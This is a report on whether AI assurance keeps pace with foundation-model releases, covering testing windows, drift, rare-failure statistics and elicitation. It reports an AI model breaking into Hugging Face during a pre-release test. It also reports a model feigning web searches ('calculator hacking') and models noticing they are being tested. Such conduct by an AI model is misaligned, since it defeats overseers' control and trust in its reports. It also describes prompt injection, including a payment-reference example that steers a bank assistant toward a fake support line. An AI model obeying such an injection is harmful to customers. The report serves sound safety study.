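# Whether AI assurance can keep pace with new foundation models and changing risks

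## What AI assurance is and what a finding depends on

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and communicating the result to people who must decide whether to rely on it. This definition follows the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024); the word "assurance" comes from accountancy. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves, and evaluating means comparing those data with a benchmark, standard or law. Communicating can mean anything from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. However, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told a conference of accountants that AI assurance had no fixed definition yet, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025). Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research for the UK government, also describes organisations that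 mean different things by the same term.

Much of this work now concerns products that run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build many different products. The provider is the organisation that develops the model or serves it to others, and a deployer uses the model in its own product or work. The assurer is whoever carries out the assurance. Under the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), that can be the developer, the deployer or an outside firm. It is less clear how independent a "third party" must be. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would allow a company's own internal audit department to qualify, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler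 and colleagues, 2026) would exclude it.

A hypothetical bank adds an assistant to its mobile app. Customers ask it about overdraft fees, foreign payments and mortgages, and it can look up a balance or freeze a lost card. The bank didn't train its own model. It pays for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and receives requests from the bank's software through an API, an interface between programs. The provider has published safety tests of the model, but none of them covers the bank's overdraft fees. The bank's board, regulator and customers would like to know whether they can trust the assistant with the job.

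### Five kinds of assurance work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful requests in four languages. Another model graded the replies, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer, and 0 for full compliance. The bank might run a simpler test, with 500 questions about fees and an answer key. Because the assurer fixes the questions in advance, results can be compared across models. One weakness is that a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

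Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and a good red-teamer adapts as the attack goes on. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Naphade's prompts included a simple kind, which puts an appeal to authority before the request. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model then follows them as if its user had given them. To test the bank's assistant, a red-teamer might send a customer one penny with a payment reference containing an instruction to recommend a fake support line, then ask the assistant about recent payments. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result, which means little without the rule they used to judge success.

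In an audit, a qualified party checks an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims against set criteria. The UK government gives the example of a company that screens job applicants with an AI system it built itself. An outside auditor obtains data and access, and finds that the model is more likely to pass people who live in a certain area. This may be bias, because home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

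Writers disagree about how audit differs from assurance. For Kim and colleagues, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after launch and with the aim of finding faults, while assurance also covers the process behind the outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. They take the distinction from business accounting and treat audit as one part of assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for nearly all of this work, including continuous monitoring. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it matters to buyers because two firms that both sell an "audit" may be offering very different amounts of work.

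Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. An obvious AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year, and the think tank CEPA also lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM as holders. The certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined how the company identifies and manages AI risks. CEPA points out that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* tell customers that they do not become certified by association, so the bank would need its own certificate. Because the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI rather than a particular model, it can remain valid when the model changes.

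Monitoring means observing a system after launch. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for everything from incident tracking to field studies. At the bank, it could be a weekly sample of real conversations that staff check for wrong answers, or an automatic alert when the system starts refusing a much larger share of questions. Monitoring draws on what customers actually typed, whereas an evaluation depends on what the testers thought they might type.

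### The layers of a deployed system

The bank's assistant is a stack of parts that customers see as one thing. Different people can change different parts.

| Layer | What it is | In the bank's assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training | The hosted model | The provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions the model reads before each conversation | "Answer only questions about this bank's products" | The bank |
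| Filters | Separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs | The provider's moderation, plus the bank's check for leaked account numbers | Both |
| Retrieved documents | Text the system looks up and hands to the model with the question | Fee schedules, terms and conditions | Whoever edits the bank's documents |
| Tools | Functions the model can call | Balance look-up, card freeze | The bank |
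| User interface | What the customer sees and types into | The chat window in the app | The bank |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three groups: model, system and surface. The provider can change the model through further training, or through quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run. The system includes prompts, filters, retrieval and tools, as well as routing (which of several models answers a given request) and the inference budget (how much computing goes into an answer). A chatbot and an API built on the same model can differ at the surface.

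What a score measures depends on which layers of the system were tested. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* because API moderation blocked every attack prompt before the models could process it. A deployer who uses the models through the same API gets that protection, at least against those prompts. But the scores don't show how the models would respond to a prompt that got past the filter, so a deployer who puts a different filter in front of the same models could not rely on those scores.

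Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested the same model in different settings. They put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, with web search on and off, three times in each condition. They collected all 4,812 responses within one week to limit changes to the system during the study. Turning on web search cut accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed whether the website or the API scored higher. The model often answered questions in one setting that it refused in another. This was an exploratory study of a single model, and the accuracy gap between website and API was only two or three points. Even so, a bank that tested through the API with search off and then launched with search on would be relying on results for a different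 system from the one it launched.

Testing a model alone can understate or overstate the risk of the system built on it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still enable harm inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model chain together many steps and tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low for a model with worrying abilities. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations nonetheless test the model alone, with isolated prompts and no particular user in mind. What counts as the system under test is partly a choice. In the scheme of *AI Safety* (2026), a system and its safeguards can together become the object of assurance one level up. For example, the provider's service, including its filters, is one component of the bank's assistant.

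### The form of a finding

A finding that somebody can use has the form: this version, configured this way, in this use, against these threats, meets this standard. For the bank it might run as follows. The model snapshot of 3 March, with the current system prompt, both filters on and no power to move money, answers retail customers' questions about fees in English; it withstands a listed set of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and at least 98 answers in 100 are correct. (A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that always refers to that version.)

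A claim that omits any one of these terms is hard to check. In the ICAEW discussion, Szpruch held that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly what it is for, and described the performance tests in OpenAI's system cards, the documents it issues with its models, as useful first steps but very generic. Even a carefully worded claim can leave out some of the terms. Brundage and colleagues' example of a conclusion at the lowest of their four levels of assurance is that three weeks of evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This gives the duration, the access and the threat but omits the version and the settings, although they ask in the same paper that a certification name the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment pathway.

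The specimen also shows how much confidence a finding deserves. Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. In the AI version that Brundage and colleagues propose, limited assurance means the auditor saw no glaring problems but took much of what the company said on trust. At the next level, which they equate with reasonable assurance, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence.

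An auditor who signs off a company's 2025 accounts is giving an opinion on a year that has ended and will not change, though fraud discovered later may prove the opinion wrong. Financial auditors have also had more than 200 years to agree on methods, as Mark Cankett of Deloitte remarked at the ICAEW conference. They have thresholds for materiality, the size at which an error starts to matter. Brundage and colleagues find no such consensus on how large a change in an AI system should require it to be certified again.

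Conventional software is a closer comparison. Emma McGuigan, AI programme lead at BCS, the chartered institute for IT, describes older systems as rule-based and deterministic, so testers could check them piece by piece against written requirements. In McGuigan's view, no finite test suite exists for AI, because the model works from statistical patterns and small changes in the input can produce unpredictable outputs. McGuigan also speaks of models that go on learning in use, but a snapshot's weights stay fixed however many customers talk to it, and the changes come from elsewhere. A fixed snapshot can still give different answers to the same question. In the study by Encarnación and colleagues, repeated runs disagreed on up to 21% of prompts, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a model will pass it again. Conventional testing can also miss serious faults. McGuigan cites Horizon,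 the UK Post Office's accounting system, which was rule-based and had passed its tests but still led to a devastating miscarriage of justice.

### Four ways a finding lapses

When the provider retires the model a bank uses, the bank has to move to a successor. Its existing finding is about the old model. Some of the results may well hold for the new one, but the bank cannot tell which ones from the old report.

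The served system can also change while its name stays the same. Many deployers call a model by an alias, a name whose underlying version the provider can change. Some changes reach them as silent updates, which affect a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where the model is identical but someone has relaxed a filter threshold, enabled a tool or rerouted some users at certain times of day. The bank can also cause configuration drift itself, for example when a product manager rewrites the system prompt.

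Sometimes the system stays the same but the conditions around it change. Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the bank raises its overdraft fee but leaves the old schedule in the document store, an answer that was right last month becomes wrong. If the bank gains customers who write in Spanish or Portuguese, its English tests cover a smaller share of the traffic. This can matter because a model can be less safe in other languages. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 for safety on the English prompts and 0.53 across all four languages. People may also start using the system for new tasks, such as when branch staff draft replies to complaints with a tool that the bank tested only on questions about fees.

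The remaining case is attackers and suppliers. Naphade ran the same 14 models on the benchmark's 2024 prompts and on newly written ones, in English and with the same grader. The models had not changed, but their scores were 0.06 lower on average on the new prompts, and DeepSeek V3.2's was 0.20 lower. The standard also changed, because the new edition adds 21 risk categories, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, based on rules and guidance issued since 2024. The bank's assistant also depends on suppliers the bank may never have examined, such as the firm that hosts the model or the developers of a software library. A break-in at one of them can undo a control that worked on the day of the test.

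Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically if one fails. Assurers can use two tools to record these conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reassessment trigger is an event or measured threshold that obliges the assurer to test again. Both depend on somebody noticing the change. The bank can log every edit to its own prompt, but it may never learn that the provider has adjusted a filter.

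## How often models are released and how long testers get

A finding about the bank's assistant may become less useful once the bank moves to another model version, and testers can find less when they have less time. It is hard to establish how long the bank will keep a version or how long testers get. A new model appears every four days by one count and every eleven weeks by another, and providers disclose testing periods for only some of their models.

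### Counting releases

OpenAI released two versions of its flagship model 75 days apart, publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Between those dates, it documented at least four smaller changes to the same family. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update to two other models on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed on 30 October for a life-sciences model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a second update to Luna, dated 29 October. If all six documents count as releases, the average gap is 15 days.

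Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates major from minor models in a similar way. One version of the dataset in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes only "mainline numbered releases" from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. Epoch gives no total, so counts for the whole industry have to come from less careful sources.

The widest count is Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026). An automated research tool compiled it from a public tracker of ten large labs, and nobody at Keenable checked the output. It includes minor versions of language models, but not image models or fine-tunes (existing models trained further for a narrower purpose). *Plotting AI model release cadence* covers only the major models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

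| What counts as a release | Period | Releases | Average gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any public language model from ten labs | 2023 | 21 | 17.4 days | Keenable |
| Any public language model from ten labs | 2024 | 55 | 6.6 days | Keenable |
| Any public language model from ten labs | 2025 | 84 | 4.3 days | Keenable |
| Any public language model from ten labs | January to July 2026 | 55 | 3.9 days | Keenable |
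| Major models from five labs | Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 44 | About 29 days | *Plotting AI model release cadence* |
| GPT-6 models, updates and addenda | September to November 2026 | 6 | 15 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's flagship only | September to November 2026 | 2 | 75 days | OpenAI |

The rise since 2023 is large enough that it would remain even if the tracker contained many errors. It is less clear whether important models are still arriving faster. Keenable also lists 27 models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index. The average gap between the latest five of them fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, but had risen to 28 days by July 2026. The speed-up also varies by company. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tested a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that only Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster, and found that two of the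 five labs it covered were doing so.

Part of the increase comes from a change in how labs package their work. Segreto argues in *The Release Clock* that labs stopped saving everything for an annual flagship and began shipping point releases, a switch they can make only once. Epoch's results roughly fit this. Progress on three of its four capability measures sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The trend for those models was two to three times as steep as for others. But releases quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so the average improvement per release may well have shrunk. The comparison is loose, because Epoch's three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, while Keenable's count covers all of the ten labs' releases.

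A model's release date can be ambiguous when some customers get access before others. In June 2026, at the request of the US government, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

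A bank that buys from one provider can ignore most of the 84 releases of 2025. It needs to know how often its own model changes and how long the old version stays available. A government institute that tests models from every large lab has a much heavier load, closer to the industry-wide count.

### How long outside testers get

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, tells providers who sign it that at least 20 business days for outside testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says the same minimum is often necessary for "substantially novel systems". That wording does not clearly cover minor updates.

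The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest list of actual testing periods, with quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen had Claude search public documents, then spot-checked and corrected the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the entry on the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives its own dates. METR is an independent evaluator that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The weekday figures are converted from the stated dates or lengths so that they can be compared with the 20 business days.

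| Model and release | Outside tester | Disclosed period | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | About 50 | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | miclchen |
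| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | At most 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
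| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days, from access to final report | 15 | SecureBio |

Only the red-teaming of GPT-4o exceeded 20 business days, and that duration is inferred from the start of the work and the launch date. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer similarly answered that the longest continuous access it had given any outside evaluator before a launch was more than two weeks and at most three.

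An evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may spend fewer than seven days testing it, and the versions can change during that time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, but the configurations OpenAI meant to launch arrived on 6 November, a week before the final report was due. Outside testers also examined other models released since June. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's own conclusions about automated AI research. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on work by the UK institute and Apollo Research, but inclusion in a system card does not indicate how many days the evaluator had.

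According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run public benchmarks and basic attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds, or repeat failed runs. Longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. The extra time can also be wasted if the model changes so much during a 20-day test that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

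Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, did not have enough time to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

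After its three working days, the UK institute reported only on whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research inside the company that built it. It found no instance of this, but noted that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other routes to harm. It later confirmed that its findings appeared representative of the final model. Apollo's case is perhaps more instructive, because a reader who saw only that Apollo had tested the model might take this as reassurance.

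Short tests can still change a product. On 30 October, four days after it got access, SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. One of its benchmarks tests whether a model will help get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, while this one refused 2.1%. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request, so the fault was in a second line of defence, which would matter if someone got past the filters. SecureBio could work this quickly partly because it already had the benchmark and results from earlier models to compare against. A test it first had to invent would have taken longer, as Apollo's would have.

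### Whether testing time is shrinking

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and that outside testers got only days, which he said was not enough.

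The disclosed periods support this only in part. The best comparisons are between periods that the same tester had with the same provider's models, and these show both increases and decreases. The UK institute had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and 19 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers do seem to have had longer with GPT-4o and GPT-4, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. But those experts worked with several versions at different stages of training, and OpenAI did not state how long each had access. Overall, testing periods seem to have been short since late 2024, with no steady trend.

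Disclosure is also voluntary and incomplete. Many models had outside testing of unknown length, and the missing periods could be longer or shorter than those in the table. As well as outside testing, OpenAI describes extensive internal tests in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and says independent organisations add other perspectives and methods. Internal teams can start earlier and see more, but the bank has to trust the results they report.

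A short test may be enough for a small release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access and minimal information might suit a minor update, with deeper access for larger jumps in capability. But it is hard to know beforehand which updates are minor. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities and no clear step up from GPT-6 Astra, yet the early variant had almost stopped refusing on the screening test. A rule that set testing time by capability alone might have allowed little time to test this model.

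The length of a testing period is also only a rough guide to how much testing took place. Researchers told Axios that they often share one access point with other testers and that it limits how many requests they can send, so they quickly reach the cap and cannot run large tests before launch. Two weeks of this access may produce less testing than one week of unrestricted use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says both the short periods and the limited access arise because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

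### Evidence that arrives late

Suppose nobody finishes testing before launch. Evidence arrives D days after release, and the version stays in use for L days. As long as D is smaller than L, the share of the version's life during which anyone has the evidence is

share = 1 − D/L

and if D is equal to L or larger, the share is zero. With D = 21, users of a version that lasts 60 days have the evidence for 65% of its life. If the version lasts 30 days, the share drops to 30%. A test that takes the full 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would cover 53% of a 60-day life and only 7% of a 30-day one. For a version that its provider replaces after 15 days, either test would finish too late to be of any use for that version.

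Each day cut from testing adds 1/L to the share. Finishing a week earlier therefore adds about 12 percentage points when L is 60 days and 23 points when it is 30, so faster testing helps most when versions are replaced most often.

L can be longer than the gap between releases, so the gap shouldn't be used in its place. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, but a customer could keep using the older model for as long as Anthropic served it. The bank can also change D. If it keeps its assistant on the old version while it spends 21 days testing the new one, it has its own evidence on the day it switches, and the share is 100%. However, it goes three weeks without the new model's improvements, including any security fixes. This works only if the provider keeps both versions available and lets the bank choose between them. If the bank calls the model by an alias, the provider may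 already have switched it to the new version.

The formula is deliberately simple. It treats all evidence as arriving at once, but SecureBio had useful results in four days and a full report in 19. It gives every day the same weight, though a new model may have few users in its first week, as GPT-5.6 did, or far more that week than in its last. It also leaves out findings about the previous version that may still hold.

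### Testing before the model is finished

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks public release, which this report has so far treated as the deadline for testing, is too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn wrote in a post quoted by Axios. The argument is that a capable model with bad aims can act while the developer is still training it or running internal tests, with access to the company's computers and perhaps the internet, so an evaluator who arrives a week before launch arrives after the danger has begun. Axios quoted the post shortly after a direct example of this risk, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a pre-release safety test.

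The argument is strongest for harm that a model causes by its own actions. It is weaker for misuse, because a stranger who wants help with a pathogen normally can't use the model until it is released. SecureBio's finding before launch came in time for OpenAI to act on it. The bank's customers, too, use the model only after the bank has launched its assistant. Testing before release remains necessary for these risks, but Hobbhahn argues that it is not early enough for harm from the model's own actions. Chan agrees that earlier testing would help, along with tighter isolation and monitoring, but doubts that any of them solves the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than the people trying to contain it.

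In September 2026, OpenAI said that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training. But it named no partner and set no terms of access, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

A more demanding proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would make developers wait before their own staff can use a model. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The wait might need to grow because some problems are hard to bring out quickly, such as those that emerge when many copies of a model work together or when one works on a long task. Training could continue during the wait, since annawang argues that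 having to stop would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Ten calendar days is well short of the 20 business days in the EU Code, but this wait would begin before internal use and repeat for later checkpoints of the most capable models.

A checkpoint from the middle of training may behave quite differently from the model that customers eventually use, so testers who start early would have to come back repeatedly or stay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares the options for evaluators who work inside a developer. A fixed period is easier for both sides to plan and may make them more willing to take part, but it is hard to choose the right length before the evaluators understand the system, and they may run out of time. A flexible period lets them debug and rerun tests, and a maximum length can keep it from running too long. With a continuous presence, evaluators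 don't have to set up again for every model, but the developer has to make the largest commitment.

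## Why a short test can miss a critical risk

An assurer can usually measure within a week how often a model fails in a known way, because the test questions and the rule for grading the answers already exist. Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes longer. Somebody has to read a wide range of the model's output, notice a pattern, decide that it is a fault and write a rule for recognising it before anyone can count how often it occurs.

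Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested models at OpenAI for both known and unknown problems. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 categories of known misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new kinds. One problem that OpenAI was not tracking when it released GPT-5.1 was "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later showed that their audit would have caught this before release, but catching one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

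A foundation model can fail in many ways because it has so many uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, lists the difficulty of predicting a general-purpose model's risks among the main challenges for evaluation. The bank has an easier job than its provider because it can write down most of what an assistant for fees and lost cards should do, though it can't predict everything customers will type.

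### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

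p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 700,000 | 0.0004% | 4 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, a provider with a million uses a day could still see 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. If the bank asks its 500 questions and the assistant never reveals another customer's details, it could still leak them in 0.6% of conversations, or 120 of 20,000 a day. The bank could tolerate that many clumsy answers about foreign payments, but that many leaks would be disastrous.

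The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 different questions. The bound doesn't apply to attackers either, because they don't pick their inputs at random and will repeat whatever works.

A test of a given size gives weaker assurance about unknown failures than about known ones. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 real conversations with it to search. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations. That threshold is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for a known failure in a sample of the same size. They also point out that a simulation of a million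 conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of the failure appearing in that simulation is about one in ten.

Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each answer came to being a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a given request would produce a harmful output, even when the model normally refused it. The highest of these probabilities followed a regular upward trend as they added requests, so they could extend it to far larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

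A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to tell a provider whether to worry. Across all the settings where the method was used to forecast the single most dangerous request, it erred on the more dangerous side, with forecasts that were too low, 34% of the time. It also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, and it extrapolates from only the ten highest probabilities. The method can help assess a known harm at a larger scale, but only after someone has identified that harm.

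### Abilities that a quick test doesn't bring out

A model may have abilities that a test does not reveal. Evaluators try to bring these out with better prompts, tools or more computing power, which they call elicitation. If they do too little of this, the model gets a low score, and they may mistake that score for the limit of what it can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a larger computing budget alone can improve a model's test results. It sets the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It measures ability by a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated horizon of the most capable models on its narrow cyber tasks from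 roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. Even so, a tester with the smaller budget would have reported a much less capable model.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves short ones unaffected. AISI found that the computing an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions of tokens for an hour's work to billions for a week's. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

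The effect of a larger inference budget on performance varies a great deal by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They compared performance at the budget evaluators typically use and at a larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
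|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The software gains were small partly because the starting budgets were already large, since AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the small typical budget, so a short test gave nearly the same result as a long one, at least with this set-up.

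Models also gained more when they got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told models whether an answer was right, and 8.3 points when they gave no hint. Attackers can often get this kind of feedback by trying an exploit and seeing whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as successful if any of its submissions was correct. That is a suitable way to measure what a model can do for a persistent attacker, but it overstates how well a model's first answer would serve the bank's customers.

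Newer models generally gained more from large computing budgets than older ones. If testers keep the same budget each year, they may underestimate each new model by more than the last. But more computing costs money, and an evaluator with only a week and a cap on requests may not be able to complete long runs.

### Tests that are too easy, and tests that cost too much

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were completing nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with the smaller budget. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them, so the next model could be far more dangerous and score only a point higher. AISI could tell that the two models were at least as capable as its hardest tasks required, but not how sharply their reliability would fall on longer tasks.

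Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it. Cisco wrote its own private test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them.

Harder tests are expensive to build. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had run a model, and each would lose its value as a test once its details became public. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model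 could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would avoid that expense but would mean running the test on other people's computers.

A benchmark can also look saturated because it counts only one attempt per question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

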